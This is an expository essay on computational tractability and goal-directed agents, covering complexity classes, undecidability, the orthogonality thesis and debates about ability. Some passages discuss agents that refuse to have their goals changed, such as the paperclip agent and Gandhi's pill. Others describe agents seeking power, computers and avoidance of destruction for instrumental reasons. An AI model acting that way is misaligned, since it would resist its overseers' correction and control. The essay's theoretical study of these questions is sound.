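# Computational Tractability as a Limit on Pursuing Goals

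## Goals, actions and the cost of working out consequences

A problem is tractable if someone could solve it with a realistic amount of computation, and intractable otherwise. Tractability matters to the theory of rational choice because an agent can have a goal and know a great deal about its surroundings, yet be unable to work out which action would achieve that goal. Sometimes it cannot even work out whether the goal is already met. Decision theorists, computer scientists and researchers in agent foundations (the study of idealised goal-directed agents) all study this inability.

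The textbook chapter *Bounded Rationality* gives an example in which someone offers you £100 to name the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds. You want the money, you are able to say "181 and 457", and the answer follows from arithmetic you already accept, but you will probably fail. Standard expected utility theory cannot account for this failure because it assumes that an ideal agent is certain of everything its evidence entails (logical omniscience).

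A goal, in this literature, is a way of ranking outcomes, and a utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses a traveller who likes Cardiff better than Bangkok and Bangkok better than Amsterdam. Any three numbers that rise from Amsterdam to Bangkok to Cardiff record that order. To also record how strong the preferences are, the numbers must reflect which lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam the traveller likes exactly as much as Bangkok. Suppose that lottery gives a 3/4 chance of Cardiff. If Amsterdam gets 0 and Cardiff gets 1, Bangkok must get 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/4. That weighted average is the lottery's expected utility, and the orthodox theory tells an agent to prefer the option where it is highest. The definition does not require the numbers to be easy to calculate.

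A policy is a rule that says which action the agent takes in each situation. A value-relevant fact is any fact that changes how good an action is by the agent's own goal. The weather in Cardiff may be value-relevant for the traveller. The factorisation of 82,717 is value-relevant for the person with ten seconds, but because it is a mathematical fact, they can't learn it by observing their surroundings.

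### Judging, predicting and searching

In *Orthogonality Thesis*, Yudkowsky imagines an agent that wants paperclips. The agent has to predict how many paperclips a given policy would produce, and search for a policy that would produce many. It also has to judge how good a predicted outcome is, a task that is easy to overlook in this example because paperclips are easy to count. Any of these three tasks can be the one that requires the most computation.

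Take a courier with thirty parcels who wants to finish the round in under 200 kilometres. Judging is trivial, because she only has to compare a total with 200. Prediction is nearly as easy: given an order of addresses and a map, she adds up the distances. Search is where the trouble lies. Thirty addresses allow about 2.7 × 10³² orders, and if she tries them one by one she will never finish. (If she wants the shortest round of all, each route is still easy to score, but she has no quick way to confirm that a good route is the best one.)

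The difficulty can instead be in prediction. Suppose an agent can press one of two buttons. The left one pays £100 if a certain digit of π is even, and the right one pays £100 if it is odd, but the digit is so far out that no existing computer could reach it. The agent has almost nothing to search through and can easily value £100, but it cannot tell what either button will do. Judging an outcome can also be hard. Suppose a collector wants to own a computer program that would run forever. She has two programs and can read every line of both. She knows exactly what she will have if she keeps the first one, but she still may not know whether it is what she wanted. One could redescribe her problem as prediction by counting the program's whole future run as part of the outcome, so the border between prediction and judging depends partly on where one takes an outcome to end.

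Chess combines easy and hard tasks. Anyone who knows the rules can recognise checkmate, and can play out a game between two fully specified policies, one for each side, to see who wins. Finding a policy that holds up against every possible reply is much harder. Ernst Zermelo proved in 1913 that either White has a winning strategy, or Black has one, or both can force a draw. *Bounded Rationality* points out that two ideal players who cared only about winning would therefore agree to a draw, or one of them would resign, before the first move.

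Search is so often the bottleneck because its crudest form repeats the other two tasks for every policy. An agent that faces k different situations with two possible actions in each has 2ᵏ policies to compare, which is about 1.1 quadrillion for fifty situations. *Bounded Rationality* gives the same number for a robot that has opinions about only fifty independent propositions. Without further assumptions, the robot's designers must store a probability and a utility for each of 2⁵⁰ possible worlds. Structure in the goal can greatly reduce the number of utilities they need to store. If the robot cares about only twenty of the propositions, and the value of each does not depend on the others, forty numbers are enough for the whole utility function.

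### Counting steps

An algorithm is a procedure a computer could follow mechanically. Theorists make this exact with the Turing machine, an idealised computer that has finitely many internal states and reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. They measure an algorithm by how its number of steps grows with n, the length of the input, usually taking the slowest case at each length. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, gives multiplication as an example. The school method multiplies two n-digit numbers in about n² steps. The fastest known method for the reverse problem, factoring an n-digit number into primes, takes roughly 2 raised to the cube root of n steps.

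An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. In exponential time, the number of steps grows at a rate such as 2ⁿ, which doubles with each extra unit of input. The last column below shows n!, the number of ways to order n things, such as the stops on the courier's round.

| n | n² | n³ | 2ⁿ | n! |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,024 | 3,628,800 |
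| 20 | 400 | 8,000 | 1,048,576 | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ |
| 50 | 2,500 | 125,000 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 3.0 × 10⁶⁴ |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 9.3 × 10¹⁵⁷ |

At a billion steps a second, 2⁵⁰ steps take about 13 days and 2¹⁰⁰ steps take about 40 trillion years. Better hardware barely helps. According to Princeton University's *Intractability*, if every electron in the universe were a supercomputer that had been running since the beginning of time, together they would have made almost no progress on a 1,000-stop routing problem by trying every order. Better algorithms help more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* credits Richard Bellman (1962) with a method that cuts the routing problem for n stops from about n! steps to about 2ⁿn², which is far fewer but still exponential.

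Complexity theorists sort yes-or-no problems into classes, three of which matter here. P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. NP contains the problems where every "yes" answer has a short certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time, even if the certificate is hard to find. PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

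A 1903 talk by the mathematician F. N. Cole illustrates the asymmetry behind NP, which is that a solution can be much easier to check than to find. Cole worked out 2⁶⁷ − 1 on a blackboard, then multiplied 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287 and got the same number. The audience could check the factors during the talk, but according to Princeton University, Cole said that finding them had taken him about three years of Sundays.

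Every problem in P is also in NP, and every problem in NP is also in PSPACE, because a machine can try certificates one at a time and reuse the same memory for each. Nearly all theorists believe that P is smaller than NP, but nobody has proved this, or even the weaker claim that P is smaller than PSPACE. Theorists have proved that P is smaller than EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time, so some decidable problems cannot be solved in polynomial time.

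Polynomial time is an imperfect stand-in for "feasible". Aaronson notes that an algorithm taking 1.00000001ⁿ steps would be faster than one taking n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps on any input anyone will ever have. Theorists still use the standard because changing the details of the machine rarely changes which problems meet it, and because the polynomial algorithms people discover tend to be usable.

### Problems with no general method

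Some problems cannot be solved by any general procedure, even with unlimited time. In a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, the logician Kurt Gödel asked how fast a machine could determine whether a mathematical statement has a proof of at most n symbols. A machine can do this by checking every string of up to n symbols, although for n = 1,000 the search would take longer than the remaining lifetime of the stars. If the proof can be any length, no general procedure can determine whether one exists. The standard way to show this uses the halting problem.

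The halting problem is to find a method that correctly determines, for any program and any input, whether the program eventually stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such method exists, and Poonen (2012) sketches the argument in *Undecidable problems*. A program is text, so it can be the input of another program or of itself. If there were a checker that always gave the right answer, we could use it to write a program H that takes any program x as input and runs the checker to find out whether x stops when given its own text. If the checker's answer is that x stops, H loops forever. If the answer is that x runs forever, H stops. When H is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The checker is wrong in either case, so it cannot exist. The proof doesn't depend on how fast the computer is, so a faster computer could not solve the problem either.

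Anyone who runs a program that stops will eventually see it stop, but if the program never stops, no amount of waiting will settle whether it does. The collector is in this position with her two programs.

A family of yes-or-no questions is undecidable when no single algorithm answers all of them correctly. Only an infinite family can be undecidable, though people often use the word for a single difficult question. For example, nobody has proved or refuted Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. But if one program only prints "yes" and another only prints "no", one of them correctly answers whether the conjecture is true. An algorithm for that question therefore exists, though nobody knows which of the two it is. The same argument applies to any finite list of questions, since some table of answers is correct. An agent facing a single hard question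 lacks a reason to trust one of the programs over the other.

Mathematicians have answered many instances of an undecidable family. The Busy Beaver number S(n) is the largest number of steps that any Turing machine with n states and two symbols can take from a blank tape before it halts. No algorithm computes S(n) for every n, because it would solve the halting problem for these machines. An n-state machine that is still running after S(n) steps never halts. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) proved that S(5) is 47,176,870, although Allen Brady had predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove its value. The proof settles 181,385,789 machines. Methods that cover large groups of machines dealt with nearly all of them, but thirteen needed individual proofs. One of the thirteen falls into a repeating pattern only after more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹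 steps. Blanchard and colleagues believe that some six-state machines are already mathematically hard, and one machine with 25 states halts exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is false.

Independence is different from undecidability, although older books use "undecidable" for both. A statement is independent of a set of axioms if the axioms neither prove nor refute it. The usual example is the continuum hypothesis, which says that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers and smaller than the set of real numbers. It is independent of ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, provided ZFC is consistent. Adding an axiom may make an independent statement provable or refutable, but it cannot produce an algorithm for the halting problem.

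Poonen shows that if a family of questions is undecidable, then any axiom system whose axioms a computer can list, and which never proves a wrong answer to one of the questions, must leave infinitely many of them independent, meaning that it proves neither "yes" nor "no". If it left none independent, a computer could answer any question in the family by listing theorems until it reached the "yes" or the "no", so the family would be decidable. The same would be true if only finitely many were independent, because a programmer could store their answers in a table.

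Researchers have built specific examples for the halting problem. *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (2016) presented one with 7,910 states. Blanchard and colleagues cite a later one with 748 states, which halts only if ZF (ZFC without the axiom of choice) contains a contradiction; versions with 636 and 432 states have not yet been verified. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, so ZF, if consistent, cannot prove that the 748-state machine runs forever. The question still has a right answer, and anyone confident that ZF is consistent should be equally confident that the machine never halts.

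By contrast, finding the prime factors of a 400-digit number that nobody has managed to factor is merely intractable. Arithmetic determines the factors, and trial division would find them if it could run for long enough.

These cases seem to affect an agent in different ways. The person with ten seconds misses out on £100 that a lucky guess would have won. The collector can want a program that never stops, and if she owns the 748-state machine she very probably has one, but she can't prove it in ZF. Do value-relevant facts that are hard or impossible to work out limit what an intelligent agent can want, what it can achieve, or only how sure it can be?

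## Is an agent limited only by how hard its goal is?

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with the orthogonality thesis, the claim that intelligence and final goals can vary independently. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. In Bostrom's 2012 version, for almost any level of intelligence and almost any final goal, some possible agent would have both.

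Yudkowsky distinguishes a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. The weak form is that if a goal is tractable, at least one possible agent pursues it effectively. This is a claim about which designs are possible, so it doesn't predict what engineers will build or imply that every design suits every goal. The strong form adds that such an agent needs no special complication, inefficiency or blind spot, and faces no difficulty "above and beyond the computational tractability of that goal".

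The last clause makes an exception for hard goals. If nobody could work out how to achieve something, an agent that wants it will also fail, and Yudkowsky would not count that failure against the thesis.

### Doing it for the money

Yudkowsky's argument for the strong form runs roughly as follows:

1. To pursue a goal well, an agent has to answer two questions. How much would a given policy yield? Which policy would yield a lot?
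2. The answers cost the same amount of computation whoever wants them, and for whatever reason.
3. So if you could answer the questions well enough to succeed for pay, an equally capable agent that simply wanted the outcome could succeed too. The agent is as tractable as its goal.

He supports the second step by imagining aliens who credibly offer a million dollars of new wealth for every paperclip people make. People would have no special intellectual trouble earning it. They would presumably buy wire and build factories, and they would still harvest food, because starving workers can't make paperclips. If there were no aliens and an agent just liked paperclips, the wire, the factories and the harvest would matter to its plans in the same way.

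Yudkowsky argues that a paperclip agent's narrow interests would not keep it from studying electromagnetism. Critics who think a lack of curiosity about the subject would handicap the agent must believe that studying it leads to more paperclips. An agent that estimates at least as well as they do would notice this too, and would study it.

Armstrong similarly argues that anyone who denies the thesis must believe that, for some goal G, a rich and highly motivated human society could not design an efficient agent that pursues G, even with a million years to work on it. They must also believe that such a society could not achieve G itself, since Armstrong counts a society as a kind of algorithm. The motivation could come from a truthful and powerful being that threatens to destroy everyone unless they produce the design, but promises never to run it, so that nobody has a moral reason to refuse.

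A society that pursues G out of fear still doesn't want G for its own sake. Armstrong's earlier draft, *General purpose intelligence*, solves this problem by putting the threatener and the threatened into a single program. One part checks whether G is being achieved and punishes or erases the rest if it isn't, and the rest cares above all about surviving. The program as a whole then pursues G. Because the first part has to tell whether G is being achieved, Armstrong limits the method to goals that are easy to check. It would work for the courier who wants to finish her round in under 200 kilometres, but not for the collector who wants a program that runs forever, because no general method can check whether a program will do so.

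Yudkowsky restricts a goal's tractability to the difficulty of finding external actions that achieve external results. He excludes the difficulty of staying interested in the goal, because otherwise nothing could refute the strong form of the thesis. Suppose every agent clever enough to run a paperclip factory eventually decided that paperclips were pointless and lost interest. A defender of the thesis could say that paperclips were a harder goal than they looked, since achieving the goal requires staying interested in it. Under Yudkowsky's restriction, the strong form is false if agents have special trouble making sure that they, or the successors they build, go on pursuing paperclips, but would have no such trouble with kindness to all sapient life.

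The payment test can't detect this kind of trouble, because people paid by aliens to make paperclips don't have to keep caring about paperclips, only about the money.

### Making the universe hash to zero

Yudkowsky's example of an intractable goal is making the SHA512 hash of a digitised description of the universe's quantum state equal 0 as often as possible. He thinks we couldn't work out how to do this even if aliens paid us.

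A hash function is a fixed rule that turns a string of bits (zeros and ones) of almost any length into a string of a set length, called a hash. For SHA512, that length is 512 bits. A computer can apply the rule to a short file in far less than a second, and the same file always gives the same hash. But the hash looks random. Changing one bit of the file changes about half the bits of the hash, and nobody can predict which ones without doing the calculation. Nobody knows a way to find a file with a chosen hash that is much better than trying one file after another.

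Suppose you want a file whose hash begins with k zeros. If each bit of the hash behaves like a coin toss, a given file works with probability 1/2ᵏ, so you will need 2ᵏ tries on average, and each extra zero doubles that number.

| Zeros wanted at the start | Average number of tries | Time at a billion tries a second |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | about a millionth of a second |
| 40 | 1.1 × 10¹² | about 18 minutes |
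| 512 | 1.3 × 10¹⁵⁴ | about 4 × 10¹³⁷ years |

Files with a hash of 0, meaning 512 zero bits, almost certainly exist. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible files of 1,000 bits, and if their hashes are spread evenly, about 2⁴⁸⁸ of them hash to 0. But these are such a tiny share of all files that nobody will ever find one by trial and error.

So far this is only a search problem, because you can predict the hash of any file on your own computer by calculating it. An agent that wants to hash the universe also has a prediction problem. A single wrong bit in its description of the universe would completely change the hash, so the description has to be perfect, but no measurement reveals the complete quantum state of a single system. The description would also have to cover the memory that stores it, and doing the calculation would alter the universe.

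To see how the two difficulties differ, suppose the agent has a perfect predictor that reports the hash any policy would produce at noon tomorrow, without using any of the agent's compute. If the agent only wants the hash to start with ten zeros, it can easily find a suitable policy by asking the predictor about a thousand or so. If it wants all 512 bits to be zero, it still can't search through enough policies. Now suppose the agent has no predictor but only has to choose between two buttons, one of which will produce a hash of 0. As with the buttons that depend on a digit of π, it can't tell which one to press, and in this case it couldn't tell afterwards whether it had pressed the right one.

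An agent whose goal is to get a hash of 0 "as often as possible" may have a reason to prefer some actions over others, even though at any given moment every action seems to have the same chance of success, 1 in 2⁵¹². If the universe is hashed at N moments, the expected number of zeros is N/2⁵¹². An agent that can increase N, perhaps by making the universe's history longer, can therefore raise the expected number without predicting a single hash. With a billion moments a second for 100 trillion years, the expected number is only about 2 × 10⁻¹²⁴, but an agent that maximises expected utility and cares only about the number of zeros will still prefer a larger one.

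If "as often as possible" means the share of moments at which the hash is 0, a longer history doesn't help, because the expected share is 1 in 2⁵¹² however long the universe lasts. Freezing the universe in one state wouldn't help on either reading, because the hash would then be 0 at every moment or at none, and the expected number of moments with a hash of 0 for a given N would stay the same.

The agent could also hope to find a flaw in SHA512, or a way to control some simplified description of the universe that still met the terms of its goal. Even a minute chance of success would give it a reason to study mathematics, acquire computers and avoid destruction. Armstrong notes that agents with very different final goals would generally benefit from gaining power and intelligence. An agent with a hopeless goal might therefore behave much like one with an achievable goal for a long time, if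 it saw even a small chance that more power would help.

Yudkowsky also describes the goal of making the number of apples on a table both even and odd. Payment would not help here either, this time because no possible outcome satisfies the goal. All outcomes therefore get the same score, and any policy is as good as any other, so finding the best one is trivial. Nothing the agent could learn would break the tie, whereas the agent that wants a hash of 0 might break its tie if it learned more.

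An agent can still have an impossible goal, so intractability seems to limit what it can achieve much more than what it can want. Armstrong's example is disproving modus ponens (the rule that takes you from "A" and "if A, then B" to "B") within classical logic. He says an intelligent agent would soon realise that this means proving classical logic inconsistent, which mathematicians have occasionally tried to do. A commenter on Jessica Taylor's 2024 essay *The Obliqueness Thesis* makes a similar point about intractable goals. The commenter doesn't find it odd that people often want things they aren't capable of achieving and sometimes make plans to become more capable.

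### Goals that need a certain kind of mind

Armstrong thinks the orthogonality thesis, taken literally, is false because some goals are about the agent's own intelligence. An agent that wants to be much less efficient might start out clever, but it wouldn't stay clever for long, and it is hard to see how it could have become clever. He also gives the example of an agent that wants to prove the Gödel statement of a more intelligent version of itself. A reasoner's Gödel statement is one that the reasoner, if consistent, cannot prove. As the agent gets more intelligent, the statement it wants to prove changes, so it never achieves its goal.

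Yudkowsky makes a similar exception for goals that specify how the agent must think as well as what it must bring about, such as making paperclips for some ultimate reason other than valuing paperclips. These exceptions don't affect the paperclip case or most goals about the outside world.

Armstrong also excludes goals so complex that an agent with them couldn't function as an intelligent being, such as a goal that takes five planets' worth of material to write down or twenty years to consult. The hash agent faces a different problem, since its goal fits in a sentence. By contrast, an agent that wants to switch a lamp on and off in the order given by a list of a trillion coin tosses needs a lot of memory to store its goal, but at each step it only has to read the next entry.

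Taylor raises the same issue for simpler minds. An animal that can't do mathematics won't value mathematical beauty as mathematicians do, and an animal whose brain is too simple for social life is unlikely to have a social animal's values. The commenter who defended intractable goals accepted this, but pointed out that it concerns whether an agent can understand a goal, not whether it can compute which actions would achieve it.

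An agent may need some intelligence to have certain goals, which is a problem for Bostrom's version of the orthogonality thesis because it covers low levels of intelligence as well as high ones. Armstrong concentrates on high intelligence because, he says, it is always possible to make an agent stupider. But making a mathematician stupid enough may also remove their ability to want an elegant proof. Yudkowsky's version avoids the problem because it claims only that some sufficiently intelligent agent could pursue each goal.

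The harder question is whether an intelligent agent could keep its goal as it changed. Yudkowsky thinks it would have a good reason to keep it. He imagines someone offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses because he doesn't want people to die and can see that they would if he took it. Similarly, an agent that wants to make paperclips would refuse to become kind, because it would then make fewer of them.

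This shows that the agent would want to keep its goal, but not that it would know how. On that question, Yudkowsky cites mathematical work on "tiling agents", which can build or become new agents with the same goals. By early 2017, researchers could describe tiling agents that reason about themselves, keep their preferences and handle uncertainty about mathematics, with any utility function the researchers chose. But the computing time these agents need grows roughly doubly exponentially with the size of the statements they consider. If it grew as 2 to the power 2ⁿ, a statement of size 10 would require about 10³⁰⁸ steps.

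Yudkowsky argues that anyone who rejects the thesis must show that researchers can make these designs efficient for some goals, such as protecting all sapient life, but never for making paperclips. This is a fair reply to someone who is sure that all intelligent agents will end up kind. It supports the strong form less well, because that form is about the difficulties real agents face, and nobody could run the designs he cites.

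The AI researcher Paul Christiano's main guess is that the thesis holds, according to Yudkowsky, who is not certain he is quoting him correctly. But Christiano gives significant probability to the possibility that only some tractable goals can survive reflection in powerful agents with limited computing power. For example, suppose an agent retrains parts of itself and needs to check that the new parts still serve its goal. It can check for a high sensor reading by looking at the sensor, but it has no such reading for human flourishing. Perhaps only goals about sensory data would then survive the retraining, and human-friendly goals might be lost. Yudkowsky points out that this would be bad news for anyone trying to build a friendly AI.

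Yudkowsky doesn't count keeping a goal as part of its tractability, so Christiano's scenario would refute the strong form. It would also show that the two questions in the first step of the argument are incomplete, because an agent that changes over time has to ask both which policy yields many paperclips and which version of itself will still care about the answer.

### Whether wanting comes apart from thinking

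In *The Obliqueness Thesis*, Taylor argues that agents don't divide neatly into beliefs, which improve with reasoning, and values, which stay fixed, as the whole argument assumes. If the strong form of the orthogonality thesis were right, an agent's values could stay the same however intelligent it became. On the opposite view, which Taylor calls diagonality, all agents would converge on the same final goals as they became more intelligent. Taylor rejects both views and argues that intelligence changes an agent's values without making all agents agree.

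One of her arguments starts from the fact that we can change an agent's beliefs and adjust its values to compensate, without changing anything it does. Suppose you think rain and dry weather are equally likely. Taking an umbrella is worth 6 to you if it rains and 4 if it stays dry, while leaving it at home is worth 0 and 8. The expected utilities are 5 and 4, so you take it. Now suppose a neighbour thinks rain is twice as likely as dry weather, but cares half as much as you do about anything that happens in the rain. For her, taking the umbrella is worth 2/3 × 3 + 1/3 × 4 = 3⅓, and leaving it is worth 2/3 × 0 + 1/3 × 8 = 2⅔. Both numbers are two-thirds of yours, and the same would be true for any other action, so she will always choose as you do.

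Taylor argues that if we can describe the same behaviour with different beliefs and different values, it would be surprising for intelligence to affect only the beliefs. She considers this one of her weaker arguments. It has a gap, because beliefs and values could be separate inside an agent even if an observer can't separate them by watching its behaviour. For example, a programmer who writes a utility function into a machine knows which lines of code contain it. Armstrong thinks the thesis is trivially true for machines built this way, because the programmer could replace one utility function with another.

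Taylor answers that no machine can really work this way in a complex environment, because calculating expected utility is itself intractable. Real agents have to use shortcuts. *Orthogonality is Expensive* argues similarly that a system can save computation by reusing what it has learned about recurring patterns, while full generality across goals takes a prohibitive amount of computation. A mind with good shortcuts for making paperclips might be slow and clumsy if given the goal of writing poetry.

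This doesn't contradict the second step of Yudkowsky's argument, which compares people who ask the same question for different reasons. The question about paperclips may be just as easy for the agent that wants them as for the one that gets paid. But this means we can't assume a given mind could exchange one goal for another without losing any of its ability.

Taylor also argues that agents change their picture of what exists as they learn, and that they have to express their values in terms of that picture. Evolution gave people desires for things like food and social acceptance long before anybody understood physics. An agent that comes to describe the world in terms of quantum fields has to decide which arrangements of those fields count as paperclips. Some of the old categories may have no exact counterpart in the new theory, so the agent has to make a choice that its original goal didn't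 determine. Taylor knows of no satisfactory general method for making such choices, though she says she would change her mind if someone found one.

This argument also applies to the payment test. Taylor largely accepts that people would make paperclips for aliens, but she notes that the test replaces a strange desire with a strange belief about what the aliens will reward. As people became more intelligent, their beliefs about the reward would change. For example, they would have to decide whether the aliens would pay for a paperclip too small to hold paper. An agent that wants paperclips for their own sake would also have to decide whether such an object counts as a paperclip, but it would have no aliens to consult.

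Some of her other evidence seems to fit within Yudkowsky's exception. She discusses a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements that no proof will ever settle. A commenter replied that if the best action depends on such a statement, no proof will settle which action is best either. The tractability clause already allows for that, because an agent working for pay would be stuck at the same point. The reply doesn't help with the paperclip made of quantum fields, where the agent has to decide what it wants before it can start calculating.

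Another commenter thought the weak form holds despite all of Taylor's arguments, at least for coherent goals expressed in terms that closely match reality. That seems right, since she mainly offers reasons to expect some combinations of goals and intelligence to be more natural than others. Nobody can yet say how large the difference is. Taylor guesses that the angle between intelligence and values is about 3 degrees, which is close to full convergence, and the commenter guesses 60. She admits it is unclear what question she is answering with her number.

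### Winning moves that you can't find

Yudkowsky says that if you *could* figure out how to achieve something if you were paid to, an agent that wants it *can* do at least as well. Philosophers have disagreed about what "could" and "can" mean when someone has the right action available but doesn't know which action it is.

In *The Rejection of Objective Consequentialism*, Howard-Snyder (1997) gives the example of playing chess against Anatoly Karpov, the former world champion. She can make any of many series of legal moves, at least one of which would beat him, but she says she still can't beat Karpov.

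She uses the example against objective consequentialism, the moral theory that you ought to do whatever will in fact have the best consequences. If you ought to do something only when you can do it, and if finding the action with the best consequences is even harder than finding the moves that beat Karpov, then the theory demands the impossible. She holds that you can do something only if trying to do it would make it very likely that you succeed. (It needn't be certain. She says that the tennis player Pete Sampras can ace most opponents, although he doesn't manage it every time.)

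Carlson (1999), in *The Oughts and Cans of Objective Consequentialism*, replies with the case of a safe whose combination is 448-961-5237. You don't know the combination, but you can dial any ten digits, so you can dial these. Carlson suggests that this is enough for it to be true that you can open the safe, because you would succeed in dialing these digits if you tried, and dialing them would open it. He adds that even if there is a sense in which you can't produce the best consequences, the moral theory doesn't require you to produce them in that sense, only to dial the digits.

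Andrić (2016), in *Is Objective Consequentialism Compatible with the Principle that “Ought” Implies “Can”?*, sides with Howard-Snyder on the meaning of "can". He borrows Eric Wiland's example that you can't write an article explaining how to cure AIDS. Andrić objects that a standard like Carlson's would imply that you can, since you can type every letter of the article. If you could write it, ordinary morality would surely require you to, and nobody thinks it does. But Andrić also thinks that Howard-Snyder's argument against objective consequentialism fails. The theory states that having the best consequences makes an action right, but it doesn't follow that the theory includes the instruction "produce the best consequences". In the chess case, your only duty is to play the particular moves that would win, and you are able to play them.

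Schwarz (2020) says in *Ability and possibility* that "can" is ambiguous. Maisy, who doesn't know the combination of a safe, can open it *effectively*, because she can do something that would in fact open it, but not *transparently*, because she doesn't know what she would have to do. The difference needn't involve skill. Charley can play the *Moonlight Sonata* but doesn't know that it is Eddie's favourite piece, so he can play Eddie's favourite piece in the first sense but not the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) describes a similar distinction between simple and intentional ability. Someone who rolls a six with a fair die was able to do so in the simple sense, but had no control over the result.

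Schwarz argues that transparent ability is usually the one that matters when we ask what someone ought to do. Even if opening the safe would prevent a tragedy, we wouldn't blame Maisy for leaving it shut. Yudkowsky's argument also depends on transparent ability, because he asks whether people could *figure out* how to earn the aliens' money. Maisy couldn't figure out how to open the safe at the first attempt, however much they offered her. If he had meant effective ability, the hash goal might not have been a good example of an intractable goal, because one of the enormous number of things people could do may well make the universe hash to 0 at noon tomorrow. The hash goal would then differ from the apples goal, which nobody could achieve in either sense.

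Intractability can therefore take away an agent's transparent ability while leaving its effective ability intact. The person with ten seconds to factor 82,717 is able to say the right numbers but can't work out in time what they are. Greater intelligence or more time can restore the transparent ability. If Maisy has unlimited attempts at ten seconds each, she can be sure of opening the safe within about 3,200 years.

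Partial knowledge also helps. If Maisy learns the first eight digits, only 100 combinations remain, so a single guess has a 1% chance of success. A chess player who understands the game a little better will last a little longer against Karpov. But as far as anyone knows, the agent that wants a hash of 0 can't make gradual progress like this. Finding a file whose hash begins with forty zeros doesn't help it find one whose hash begins with forty-one.

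## When computational hardness stops an agent and when it does not

Finding the shortest route for a courier is NP-hard, which means that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Nearly all theorists believe that P does not equal NP, and therefore that no such algorithm exists. Couriers can still deliver their parcels without finding the shortest route, and many drive fairly short ones.

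The two facts are compatible because NP-hardness rules out less than it seems to. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm finds the best answer to every instance of the problem, where an instance is a particular set of addresses on a particular map. But an agent may face mostly easy instances, accept a nearly best answer, or have only one instance to solve. It also matters whether the instances arise naturally or come from an opponent who wants the agent to fail.

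### Typical instances

A problem is hard in the worst case if every fast algorithm fails on some instances. Average-case hardness depends on how instances are drawn at random, and it means that every fast algorithm fails on a large share of them.

In an election, a voter whose favourite has no chance may get a better result by ranking her second choice first. In *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election* (1989), Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick described a voting rule under which it is NP-hard to work out whether any false ballot would make a chosen candidate win, even for a voter who knows all the other ballots. They suggested that this hardness might protect elections from such manipulation.

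In *Elections Can Be Manipulated Often*, Friedgut, Kalai and Nisan (2008) studied elections where voters rank three candidates at random and the voting rule treats all candidates alike and isn't close to making one voter a dictator. They proved that a random voter who switches to a random false ranking has a non-negligible chance of getting a result she likes better. That chance shrinks only polynomially as the electorate grows. Three candidates can be ranked in just six ways, so a voter who knew the other ballots could try all six. Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel (2010) proved a similar result for four or more candidates, and as candidates are added, the number of rankings soon becomes too large to try them all.

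A voting rule can be NP-hard to manipulate and still give little protection, because a voter who guesses will sometimes succeed. The level of protection in real elections may differ, because voters don't rank candidates at random and a would-be manipulator rarely knows how everyone else will vote.

As far as anyone knows, finding a file with a chosen SHA512 hash is hard for practically every hash, so an agent with this goal can't expect to get an easy case.

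### Nearly best answers

In 2006, a team that included David Applegate, Robert Bixby, Vašek Chvátal and William Cook found a tour of 85,900 points from a chip-design problem and proved that it was the shortest possible. Nobody has done this for 1,904,711 towns and cities around the world, but Keld Helsgaun found a tour of them that is at most about 0.05% longer than the shortest.

Researchers can bound how much longer a tour is than the shortest one without knowing the shortest one's length. They relax the rules, for example by allowing several separate loops instead of a single tour. The relaxed problem is easier to solve, and its best solution can't be longer than the shortest tour, because every tour still satisfies the relaxed rules. If the courier's tour is 201 kilometres and the best relaxed solution is 200 kilometres, she knows her tour is at most 0.5% longer than the shortest one.

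These results are for particular maps, but a method that Nicos Christofides published in 1976 gives a guarantee for every map on which a detour is never shorter than the direct route. It runs in polynomial time and never produces a tour more than 1.5 times as long as the shortest. If the distances can be arbitrary numbers, such as air fares, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a tour within any fixed multiple of the best one unless P equals NP.

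An agent therefore can't get around every hard problem by accepting a slightly worse answer. Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij (2011) made this point about psychology in *Bayesian Intractability Is Not an Ailment That Approximation Can Cure*. Many psychologists model the mind as finding the most probable explanation of what it perceives. Calculating this exactly is NP-hard in general, and defenders of these models often replied that the brain only approximates it. Kwisthout and colleagues pointed out that approximating it is NP-hard too, in several natural senses of "approximating". They argued that modellers should instead identify which restrictions on the inputs make the task tractable, then check whether people's circumstances meet them.

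Whether a nearly optimal answer is useful also depends on the goal. A courier who wants to save petrol loses little by driving 201 kilometres instead of 200. If she is paid only for routes of 200 kilometres or less, the 201-kilometre route earns her nothing.

### One instance

NP-hardness describes how the work grows as instances get larger. A single instance can't be NP-hard, just as it can't be undecidable, because some short program prints the right answer. The agent still has to find that program, so it may be unable to factor a particular 400-digit number. But the difficulty of factoring that number doesn't follow from any theorem about numbers in general.

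The courier can't try every delivery order for her thirty parcels, but Bellman's method needs only about 2³⁰ × 30², or 10¹², steps. A computer that takes a billion steps a second and has enough memory would finish in about 16 minutes. The method's running time grows exponentially, which would make it useless for a hundred parcels but doesn't stop her from using it for thirty.

Her instance may also have structure that makes it easier. If all thirty addresses are on one long road, she can drive to one end and deliver on the way to the other. Real maps are rarely this simple, but most are far from the hardest ones a mathematician could construct.

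### Instances that an opponent chooses

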